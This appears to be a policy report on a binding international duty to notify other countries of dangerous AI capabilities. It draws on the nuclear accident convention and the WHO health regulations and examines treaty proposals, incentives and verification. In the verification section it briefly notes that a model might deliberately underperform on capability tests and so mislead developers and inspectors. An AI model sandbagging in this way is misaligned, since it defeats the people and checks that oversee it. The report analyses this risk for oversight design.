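An institute could also combine the two by sending a short alert after one success in the first ten attempts, running 30 more attempts, and then confirming or withdrawing the alert. Each year, it would withdraw about 35 of the 36 false alerts and still miss fewer than one of the ten dangerous models.

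## Two binding models: nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Governments already have binding duties to warn one another about nuclear accidents, under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and about disease outbreaks, under the 2005 International Health Regulations. Both agreements can require notice of a danger before it has hurt anyone abroad, as a rule on AI capabilities would. But they work partly because other countries can detect radiation or infection themselves, while outsiders usually cannot detect what an unreleased model can do.

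### How Chernobyl came to light

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. At about 10 a.m. on April 28, Sweden's radiation authority heard that alarms at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant had gone off as workers were leaving. The plant sent home everyone not needed for immediate operations, although radiation inside the reactor buildings was normal.

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the search for the source. A research centre 200 km down the coast also reported abnormal radiation, as did Finland and Denmark. Soon after noon, Sweden's defence research institute, which monitored the air for signs of nuclear tests, analysed a sample from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances showed that there had been a reactor accident, and weather data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union.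 By about 1 p.m., three hours after the first report, the institute had five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

Sweden's embassy in Moscow raised this with Soviet officials, who repeatedly denied it until the Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, according to Kyiv Post. The radioactive cloud had reached Sweden on April 27, so a warning on the day of the accident would have arrived before the cloud, and Swedish authorities could have prepared their main protective measure, keeping dairy cows off contaminated grass.

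### What the 1986 convention requires

Governments agreed on the convention quickly. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ordered a draft on May 21, according to the agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on July 21 and had a text by August 15. The agency's members adopted it on September 26, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force on October 27.

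The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the drafters worked from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1984 and the Soviet Union had helped write. Those guidelines had not produced a prompt warning about Chernobyl. When a reporter asked what a treaty would have changed, IAEA head Hans Blix replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". Most international commitments on AI are still voluntary guidelines.

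The IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) requires a country to give notice of an accident if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and if the release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect radiation safety in another country. The duty covers private companies under the country's jurisdiction as well as the state's own facilities.

The country must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected what happened, when and where. It can notify affected countries directly or through the IAEA, which must pass the notice on to its other members. The country must then send details as they become available, including the cause, the expected course of the accident, the weather and any protective measures. Every country must name a contact point that is available at all times. Such a contact could have received OpenAI's warning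 to Australia.

The convention relies heavily on countries' good faith. It sets no deadline in hours and no radiation level above which notice is compulsory, and it gives the IAEA no power to inspect a suspected site. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but countries may opt out, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

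The binding duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Several countries wanted to include them, and the compromise was an article under which countries "may notify" others of accidents outside that duty. The five nuclear powers of the time separately pledged to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. France's expert added that a country implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security.

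### The argument over the trigger

Italy thought the duty was too narrow. Its expert wanted notice of every accident with a significant release, because other countries need time to prepare before it is clear where the radiation will go. Switzerland wanted notice of any accident that led a government to protect its own population from radiation. The Swiss expert also warned that countries would interpret "radiological safety significance" very differently, as European governments had done with international radiation limits after Chernobyl.

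The Soviet explanation for the delay suggests they were right. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, said officials had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. If so, the convention might not have helped, because the government that has the accident is the first to judge whether it could affect other countries. The Swiss rule would have required notice on April 27, the day the Soviet Union evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat and the day before the alarms at Forsmark.

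A similar rule could work for AI. Companies and governments disagree about where capability thresholds lie, but they can fairly easily establish that a developer has restricted a model because of what it can do. A duty to report such restrictions would have covered Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, even though the company had no formal cyber threshold. But a developer careless enough to take no precautions would have nothing to report, so the rule could only supplement a threshold based on test results.

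### The convention in use

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, including four international organisations. The two best-known tests of the system since 1986 went very differently.

On March 11, 2011, the day of the earthquake off Japan, the IAEA learned that four nuclear plants, including Fukushima Daiichi, might be damaged (IAEA 2011). IAEA slides show that it issued its first status report, one page long, that same day. By June it was issuing 24-page reports, and by the end of the year it had issued more than 130 reports. This is good evidence for sending a short first notice and following it with updates.

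In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that is not normally in the air. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, concluded in *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that it must have come from an uncontrolled release. No other artificial radioactive substances were found, which ruled out a reactor and made the likely origin a plant that reprocesses spent fuel or makes radioactive sources. ASN noted that no country had told the IAEA it was responsible, "as required by the 1986 convention".

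On November 20, 2017, Russia's weather service reported ruthenium at 986 times the usual level at a station near Mayak, a nuclear site in the southern Urals. The next day, Russia denied any incident at its nuclear facilities, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). An international commission investigated the release, but in July 2018 ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, expressed regret that the commission had reached no joint conclusion.

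The narrow trigger may have given the responsible country an excuse not to notify anyone. ASN found no risk to people in France, so a government could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" abroad. Other countries could tell from hundreds of measurements that a release had happened and roughly where, but they could not make anyone admit to it.

### The four questions of the health regulations

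The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote the International Health Regulations after the outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. The old version required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, and China did not report it to the WHO until February 2003. The new regulations, in force since June 2007, require countries to report any event that might become an international public health emergency, whatever its cause.

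A government that learns of such an event answers the four questions of a "decision instrument". If at least two answers are yes, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment. It must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, without going through the questions.

The table applies the questions to the first pneumonia cases reported in Wuhan and, with "public safety" in place of "public health", to OpenAI's warning about its Astra model.

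| Question | Wuhan, December 31, 2019 | Astra, August 7, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the impact serious? | Yes, because seven of 27 known patients were severely ill | Yes, if the official counts attacks the model could carry out |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes, because nobody knew the cause | Yes, if earlier models lacked the ability |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Unclear | Yes, because people in many countries would use the model |
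| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably, given what happened with SARS | Possibly, since the US government had forced two Anthropic models off the market in June |

Both would qualify, although Astra would not meet Gomez and colleagues' eight-question test. The health regulations are more forward-looking, since their definition of an "event" includes "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". A model that can break into well-defended systems similarly creates a potential for harm. The list of diseases to be reported without applying the questions works like the immediate triggers in Gomez and colleagues' test.

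The 24-hour limit is less strict than it sounds because it starts only once the government has assessed the event, and national officials have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report. The regulations set no deadline in hours for a clinic or local health office to inform the national government. An AI treaty with the same gap would not stop a company from waiting 29 days to tell anyone.

### How the WHO uses unofficial reports

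The WHO can collect reports from doctors, the press or other countries without waiting for a government to notify it. When a report suggests a possible emergency, the WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it. The government has 24 hours to give an initial reply or acknowledge the request. If it refuses to cooperate and the risk is large enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. The WHO can also keep a source's identity confidential where this is justified.

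Countries must also, as far as practicable, tell the WHO within 24 hours of finding evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller.

The early weeks of COVID-19 show both the value of these powers and their limits.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 30, 2019 | Internal notices from Wuhan's health authority leak online |
| December 31 | The authority publishes a notice about 27 cases; the WHO's office in China finds it on the authority's website |
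| January 1, 2020 | The WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| January 3 | China gives the WHO information on 44 cases |
| January 11 | The virus's genome becomes public |
| January 20 | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| January 30 | The WHO declares an international emergency |

The WHO learned of the outbreak from a website and began asking questions the next day, when it might otherwise have waited longer for a formal notice. But it could not make China answer fully. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, more than a week before the genome became public. On January 3, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in private messages.

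The WHO was also slow. An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO concluded in 2021 that the agency could have declared the emergency on January 22, eight days before it did.

Most of the delay in responding to West Africa's Ebola epidemic had causes other than late notification. The first known patient fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, but local clinics did not recognise the disease, and Guinea notified the WHO only in March 2014. The WHO declared an emergency on August 8, more than four months later. A notification rule could not have helped the clinics recognise Ebola sooner, and it did not make the WHO act faster once it knew.

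WHO members adopted amendments to the regulations on June 1, 2024, and these took effect on September 19, 2025. They keep the four questions and the 24-hour limit, and add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. Amendments bind every party that does not reject them in time, whereas a government must take a formal step to join the nuclear convention. The older text still applies to countries that rejected the amendments, including the United States and Italy. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, also left the WHO in January 2026.

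### Why governments delay

A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism. To limit these losses, the regulations require countries to avoid unnecessary restrictions and to explain to the WHO any that go beyond its advice. Countries often ignore these rules. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on November 24, 2021, and Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the next day. Dozens of other countries soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that these countries were punishing South Africa for being good at sequencing viruses.

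Thailand's government seems to have kept quiet about an outbreak of bird flu. In January 2004, it confirmed the disease after days of denials, and Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra admitted that officials had suspected it for a couple of weeks. Thaksin said they had wanted to avoid panic. Critics thought they had been protecting poultry exports, and importers did ban Thai chicken once the news was out.

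These cases show that reporting an outbreak honestly can hurt a country and that governments know this. They do not show how many days fear of bans delays a report on average, because few governments admit to the motive and a government hiding an outbreak can look much like one that has missed it. South Africa reported promptly despite the risk, but its experience may have made the next country less willing to do the same.

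AI developers have similar reasons to hesitate, since a report may delay a release or send customers to a competitor. A treaty could forbid countries from banning a model merely because its developer gave notice. But governments would want to remain free to act on the notice's contents, and experience with the health regulations suggests that frightened officials may not keep a promise of restraint.

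### What carries over to AI

Detection by other countries is the part of the nuclear and disease systems that carries over least to AI. Radiation set off alarms more than 1,000 km from Chernobyl, and Thailand found a COVID-19 case in a traveller from Wuhan on January 13, 2020, a week before China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. An ability inside an unreleased AI model leaves no such trace. Foreign testers can examine a model after its release, and a duty like the one to report infected travellers could require their governments to report what the testers found, but by then attackers could be using the model too.

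The best substitute is people who already have access, such as employees and hired testers. Suppose an employee told an international office that a model could switch off the safety limits on industrial controllers. Under rules like the WHO's, the office would keep the employee's name confidential and ask the developer's government to verify the claim, and the government would have to respond within a day. But a government with no reporting law might truthfully reply that it knew nothing about the model. Li's treatment also shows that a right to use unofficial reports is of little use if people expect to be punished at home for making them.

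The nuclear convention covers private operators, including the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, so the fact that AI developers are private companies is a smaller difference than it might seem. The bigger difference is that governments license reactors and can inspect them, so they have ways to learn about an accident. An international notification duty for AI would therefore need national reporting laws to go with it.

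The hardest problem is that an AI capability can be valuable to the country that has it. Unlike an outbreak, a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to any intelligence agency. In 1986, governments protected military secrets by leaving weapons out of the binding duty to notify. That was tolerable because power stations and warheads are separate objects. But the same AI model can protect a hospital's network and attack a foreign ministry's, so a national security exemption could remove many of the reports that other countries most need.

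Limiting what a notice contains is a partial answer. The nuclear convention requires a country to report the accident and the radiation it released, which it can do without handing over the design of its reactor. An AI notice could similarly use a tearline to withhold design details, but it would still reveal that the ability exists, which may be enough to make a rival try to build it. This objection does not apply where a developer has already announced the ability, as OpenAI did with Astra. It is strongest for models that a company or its government would prefer to keep quiet about, which are also the models for which other countries most need a binding rule.

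### What nine industries learned about reporting

An AI treaty would depend heavily on reports from companies and individuals, so it matters which reporting systems get people to come forward. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews American systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The review covers incidents and excludes whistleblowing and attacks on AI systems, so its findings apply to capability reports only by analogy.

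Research has found that few systems both punish wrongdoing and help an industry learn from mistakes. People who expect a fine will not volunteer information. Aviation therefore separates the two functions. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power over airlines and removes names before passing the information on. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1975.

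A neutral host is not enough. NASA runs a similar scheme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined it, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect AI would resemble rail more than aviation. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and the industry has almost no unions, which help run one of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

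This is an argument for legally requiring companies to report. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's main database come from medical device manufacturers, which have to submit them. Laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, perhaps because companies became more careful.

Legal duties have to be worded precisely. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed the loophole. The phrase "radiological safety significance" in the nuclear convention is open to the same kind of evasion, and a duty to report "significant" AI capabilities would be too.

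Reports from staff and outsiders add to what companies must submit. In the longer version of the review, Wei and Heim (2025) describe a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One main system supplied most of the reports, but air traffic staff contributed 7% of the total and added details to another 7%. Individuals could matter more in AI, because before a model's release they may be the only source apart from the company. Legal protection would probably lead more of them to report. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report.

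Wei and Heim also recommend including near misses, which are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An international office could not read every report of an AI incident or near miss. In other industries, national and international systems concentrate on incidents that are severe, point to a larger danger or offer lessons for a whole industry, and leave the rest to local or specialised systems.

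Having too many separate reporting systems also causes problems. American companies face at least 45 federal requirements from 22 agencies to report cyber incidents, and some of these requirements overlap. AI developers already have different forms and deadlines in the EU and California, and New York will add its own in January. If governments create an international duty to report, a common form would let a company write its report once and let its home government forward the parts that other countries need.

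## Proposals for a binding international duty, and what stands in the way

No treaty obliges a government to tell other countries that an AI model has reached a new capability level. Researchers have proposed agreements that would come close to creating this duty, and Britain wants the G20 to agree in 2027 on the disclosure of AI risks. A binding duty faces large obstacles. A country may put itself at a disadvantage by sharing what it has discovered, and it is hard to prove that a country has withheld a discovery. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, also rejects global governance of AI.

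### Four proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and combines parts of them into a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would cover models trained with more computation than a threshold that AI safety institutes would set and revise. The institutes or other public bodies would test each of these models during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the treaty's members would have to ensure that the developer paused. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty should ideally apply to military models too, and that it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

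The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a broader plan in Venice in September 2024. The resulting *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for "emergency preparedness agreements", under which national authorities would commit to registering models, requiring disclosures, reporting incidents, and setting tripwires and contingency plans. An international body would check that countries adopted these measures. The scientists also want early-warning thresholds, capability levels at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Developers would have to show their own national authority that their models did not cross any red lines.

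*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies tell their government before a very large training run, and that national institutes share this information with one another. Over time, the institutes' network would grow into an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that set standards and monitored compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, which developers need, to countries that the agency had not found compliant.

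Britain's plan is the least detailed, but it has a government's backing. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). One is that developers should disclose what they know about the dangers of their models and report incidents promptly. The others concern human control, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Burnham had raised the idea of a global agreement in September, presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants G20 members to agree on the Compact at their summit in November 2027, but accepts that governments may have to start on safeguards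 sooner.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Who receives the information | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training computation above a threshold | Submit to audits during development | Network of AI safety institutes | Members must have the developer pause an unacceptably risky model |
| IDAIS Venice statement | Registration of models; early-warning capability thresholds; incidents | Register, disclose, report and prove safety | National authorities, which coordinate through an international body | Possible loss of access to other countries' markets |
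| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | A planned training run above a computation threshold | Notify in advance and share test results | Home government, then other institutes and the agency | Loss of access to advanced chips |
| Manchester Compact | Risks and incidents, not yet defined | Be open about risks and report incidents quickly | Governments and the public | None announced |

None of the four proposals sets a deadline by which one government must warn another about a new capability. They would also have produced different results for OpenAI's Astra. Under the conditional treaty, institutes would have tested the model during development and might have known about its hacking ability before OpenAI's statement on August 7. Under Belfield's plan, they might have learned months earlier that OpenAI was about to train a large model, but not what it would be able to do. The Venice plan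 would have brought the evidence to an American authority, but disclosure abroad would have depended on an agreement that countries have not yet written. The Compact might have changed nothing, since OpenAI was already fairly open about what it knew.

A treaty based on computation would also need a threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found international proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took about 2 × 10^21 operations, so the lowest threshold would have covered a model that could barely write a coherent page. The threshold would need frequent revision. One proposal has members meet yearly to review it, while other researchers want a review every couple of months. Leaving revisions to the institutes, as the conditional treaty would, seems better than reopening a treaty each time.

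### What a country loses by warning a rival

An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive problem. Suppose two rival countries each discover a dangerous new capability. A country that receives a warning gains 5 points because it has more time to prepare. The sender loses 3 points because its rival learns what is possible and may catch up sooner.

| | B warns A | B stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
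| **A warns B** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A loses 3, B gets 5 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 5, B loses 3 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is 3 points better off staying silent, and the same is true of B. Both therefore stay silent and get nothing, although each would get 2 points if both sent warnings. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes if the danger is shared. Suppose the model can help someone design a virus. If B uses the warning to improve its screening of DNA orders, A is safer too, because an outbreak in B would reach A within days. If B's better defences are worth 4 points to A, sending a warning leaves A 1 point better off, even if B never sends one back.

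A country also has more reason to warn others if its silence is likely to be discovered. Suppose that a country caught hiding a capability loses 10 points because others trade less with it or stop warning it. With a 40% chance of being caught, it loses an average of 4 points by staying silent, which is more than the 3 points it loses by warning. The break-even chance is 30%. The two effects can add up, so neither has to be large.

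| Situation | Cost of warning | What A gains by warning | Better choice for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure rivalry | 3 | 0 | Silence, by 3 |
| Shared danger | 3 | 4 | Warning, by 1 |
| 40% chance that silence comes out | 3 | 4 | Warning, by 1 |
| Partly shared danger, with a 20% chance that silence comes out | 3 | 2 + 2 | Warning, by 1 |

This example assumes the countries are equals, which makes the case for a treaty look stronger than it is. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If discoveries came in the same proportion, the United States would send five warnings for each one it received from China. In a pure rivalry, it would lose 15 points from the warnings it sent and gain 5 from the one it received, a net loss of 10, while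 China would have a net gain of 22. The United States would then be worse off than with no treaty, even if both sides complied perfectly. It would benefit only if each warning it sent also gained it more than 2 points in shared safety, or if it received something else in exchange, such as commitments on the security of model weights.

Real governments don't know these numbers, which makes cooperation harder. Mengesha points to experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know exactly where the catastrophic threshold lies, their investment collapses because each expects the others to hold back, even if they understand the stakes and would all prefer to cooperate. Agreed capability thresholds might therefore strengthen governments' incentives to cooperate, as well as improve the science.

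The best answer to the incentive problem is a serious penalty. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found international treaties have worked better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. Belfield's chip controls fit that description. Companies have to keep buying new generations of chips to stay competitive, and some steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. A country could not easily stockpile enough chips to ignore the penalty.

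However, the penalty is weakest against the United States, which has the most to report. American companies design many of the most advanced chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control other essential steps in chipmaking and could in principle cut off American developers, but they are all American allies, and it is hard to imagine them doing so over a late notice.

### Proving that someone kept quiet

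To show that a country broke a duty to notify, others would have to prove that a model had a capability that required notice, that someone responsible knew, and that no notice followed. The evidence for the first two is usually inside the developer. The developer could also reply that its tests had missed the capability, which might well be true.

Most of the methods researchers have proposed for checking an AI treaty would not settle this, because they detect computation. Satellites and infrared cameras can find large data centres, and customs and energy records can show where chips went. Belfield describes two methods that work from a distance. An inspector could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The time a chip takes to answer also limits how far away it can be, so a long delay could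 reveal that someone had moved it to another country.

These methods could expose a secret training run, but they can't show whether the finished model can write a working attack on a power station. Belfield also acknowledges that the plan would be much less useful if developers learned to train leading models with far less computation or across many small sites.

One reply is to require regular reports. Every developer of a registered model would have to file its results on a fixed set of tests at fixed points, even if it had found nothing. A missing report would be obvious, and a false one would be a lie about a particular model on a particular date. Inspectors could then repeat the tests on a random sample of models. If they checked one model in three and would find a hidden ability nine times out of ten, a developer hiding one would have a 30% chance of being caught, which is the break-even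 point in the example. Checking a few more models would make honest reporting the better choice, as long as the penalty was actually imposed.

This would require access to models, and countries have often resisted inspections. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control agreements during the Cold War. The agreements the superpowers reached in the early 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that did not need the other side's cooperation. The IAEA adopted its model agreement on inspections only about 13 years after its founding. Such access is possible, since the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can now inspect a site when a member suspects cheating, but a treaty might go without it for years.

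IDAIS therefore wants governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification, including ways for one country to check another's claims without learning its secrets. Such methods could eventually confirm a developer's test results and a state's declarations of large training runs. Even then, a model that deliberately underperformed on its tests could mislead both the developer and the inspectors. The methods would also do little about a model that an intelligence agency trained and kept in a classified facility, unless the agency's government declared it.

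### Secrets that a notice could reveal

Companies worry that inspectors will learn their trade secrets, and they have defeated a treaty measure on these grounds before. In the 1990s, according to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. Belfield suggests that inspectors of AI data centres should look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. That would protect a company's methods, but it would keep inspectors from seeing what its models can do.

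The NSA assesses the hacking abilities of American models in secret, and other countries' institutes may lack the clearance to repeat the most sensitive tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes would therefore have to accept each other's results. Close allies might do this, but China would have little reason to believe an American statement that a model had passed.

A tearline would let a government share a conclusion without the test behind it, but rivals would still learn what is possible. This objection is serious when no other developer could have made the same discovery for years. It is weaker for hacking, where open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones within months. A country that keeps a new hacking ability secret protects a lead of several months at most, and other countries lose that time to prepare.

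The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each government that receives a detailed notice has a 1% chance of leaking it before defenders are ready. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With all 193 UN members, it is about 86%. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring a short warning to every member and limiting the details to those with a secure way to receive them and a specific need, such as the country where a vulnerable controller is made. The short version would also reduce what the sender loses by notifying. If that loss fell from 3 points to 1 in the earlier example, silence would be worse than notifying whenever the chance of being caught was above 10%.

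### What governments have said

American officials have consistently opposed global rules. In 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that concern about existential risk was an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In the full speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI policy must suit the needs of particular people and so must be local, that centralised control increases the danger of tyranny, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

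The United States has also used its G20 presidency to promote this view. In September 2026, before G20 ministers met in North Carolina, a White House official said the country would press members not to create new organisations to regulate AI development, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). The ministers' agreed text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), favours policies that "intentionally promote innovation". In the version published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, ministers aim to focus new regulation on issues that existing rules cannot address and to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks". The G20 works by consensus, and Burnham now has to persuade its members to go considerably further.

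The United States accepts some international commitments. Brookings reports that it signed the Delhi Declaration at the February summit, along with China, the EU and dozens of other governments and organisations. It had refused to sign the previous year's summit statement in Paris. In September it also agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. It therefore seems to object more to binding rules and central bodies than to exchanging information, which it prefers to do voluntarily and with partners it has chosen.

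China's government speaks much more warmly of global governance. It wants the UN to be the main forum and is also founding its own World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Tanner and colleagues, Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. That description includes no duty to disclose what a Chinese model can do. China might support such a duty if it applied equally to American companies, which would have more to report, but its general support for international institutions is not evidence that it would.

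The EU has the most demanding binding rules of the three, and in September its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called guardrails for AI inevitable (Axios, 2026). At the UN's July dialogue in Geneva, the European Commission's Roberto Viola stressed the need for independent science and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. His remarks fell well short of proposing a treaty on notification. The EU has also been loosening its own law, and this summer it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

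Other governments have asked for more. At the November 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, which Trump boycotted, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI and said that systems affecting life, security or public trust must be "responsible and auditable", according to Deccan Herald.

A binding duty could reach American companies without Washington's consent, which is the best reply to the political obstacle. The AI Act already applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, and IDAIS's proposal to tie market access to global standards would extend this to more countries. If the EU, Britain, India and Japan all demanded the same notice at the same time, a developer would probably find it easier to comply than to leave those markets. But this power works through sales, so it is weakest for a model that the company uses only internally or that the US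 government has asked it to keep secret.

Political positions can also change quickly. The administration that rejected global governance in February proposed a notification mechanism to China in September, after the release of Mythos. Scholefield and colleagues expect that a treaty may need a shift of this kind, and that people may respond only to evidence of actual harm. They want incident reporting to come first so that this evidence exists. This is realistic, but countries would then agree to warn each other only after a disaster that a warning might have prevented.

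Britain has a political difficulty of its own because, until it passes a law on AI models themselves, it will be asking other countries to make developers disclose risks while relying on voluntary cooperation at home. According to Business Quarter, Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, for which the government has no timetable. A parliamentary committee had called for comprehensive legislation in September. Britain does plan to require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but only an attack would trigger that duty.

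### Countries that could not use a notice

A treaty would also need governments that can judge whether a warning about a model is serious. Many have no office that could do this, and the World Internet Conference found that even the 24 countries it studied were generally weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions. A government without such an office might leave a technical notice unread, or become more alarmed than the danger warranted.

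This is a weak reason to reject a duty, though it is a reason to design the notice well. Receiving a warning takes much less expertise than testing a model, and a notice like the tearline about industrial controllers would name the affected equipment and the first steps to take.

For harder judgements, countries could share an institute. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal for regional institutes that would support states without the staff or money to audit models. One in East Africa, for example, could receive notices for Kenya and its neighbours, repeat a test where it had access, and explain the result to each government. Burnham has offered other countries AISI's help, which could start sooner. But a country that relied on AISI would depend on the judgement of both Britain and developers, since AISI needs developers' permission to test their unreleased models.

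Like the IAEA, Belfield's agency would have a dual mandate to check safety and spread the benefits of the technology, for example through training and access to computing. Belfield notes that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA. Many have no nuclear power stations, so the help it offers is presumably part of the attraction. Governments ranked capacity-building first in the UN's consultations on AI, which suggests that a similar offer of help could attract them. However, the agency would cost far more than a notification office, and the countries that have the technology would have to pay for most of it.

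### Models that anyone can download

A notice is least useful after a developer has published a model's weights, because attackers then have the model too. The developer may not know what the model could become capable of, because others can add new skills through further training. That training may take far less computation than any treaty threshold, so it would not trigger a notice.

Several of the most advanced open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, come from China, but Belfield expects that the agency would probably consist of American allies because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. If so, the plan would give its members little warning about the models that spread most easily. Belfield argues that, unlike existing controls, the chips agreement would offer China a way to regain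 access to advanced chips if others could verify its safety assurances. That might appeal to Chinese developers, but their government would first have to accept standards it had no part in writing.

The conditional treaty handles open-weight models better, if China joins, because its audits happen during development. The developer of a large open-weight model needs a large cluster of chips, as its competitors do, so institutes could test the model before publication, while a pause was still possible.

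A warning about a closed model can also serve as a warning about open ones. If an American company reports that its unreleased model can find serious software flaws unaided, other governments can expect an open-weight model to do the same some months after release, and they can start preparing without a notice from the second developer. This is probably the strongest reply, because it works even if the makers of open-weight models never join a treaty. But if an open-weight developer reached a dangerous capability before everyone else, there would be no earlier notice.

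The World Internet Conference lists coordinated governance of open models among its five priorities for joint action. Few countries are ready for this. Fewer than 30% of the countries the conference studied had relatively stable arrangements for overseeing data, supply chains and open-source software.

### Whether voluntary notice would work better

Supporters of voluntary notice can point out that it is available now. Scholefield and colleagues describe several researchers who consider an AI treaty infeasible in the near future, because the major powers are rivals and treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify. They would build on existing bodies, using declarations, codes of conduct and shared norms that might later lead to binding agreements. The thresholds in a voluntary scheme can also change as quickly as the technology does.

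Mengesha argues that transparency may substantially improve coordination even without a legal commitment, because much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what others will do. Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans, which would let companies and governments take one another's plans into account when preparing their own. Binding rules would be better where strong institutions can verify and enforce them, but such institutions don't yet exist for AI. On this view, a voluntary arrangement only has to improve on the present lack of coordination, which is a low standard.

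There is some evidence that developers will cooperate when nobody can force them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the US government had reviewed Astra before release. He noted that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it." Voluntary reporting can also be more candid, as it has been in American aviation.

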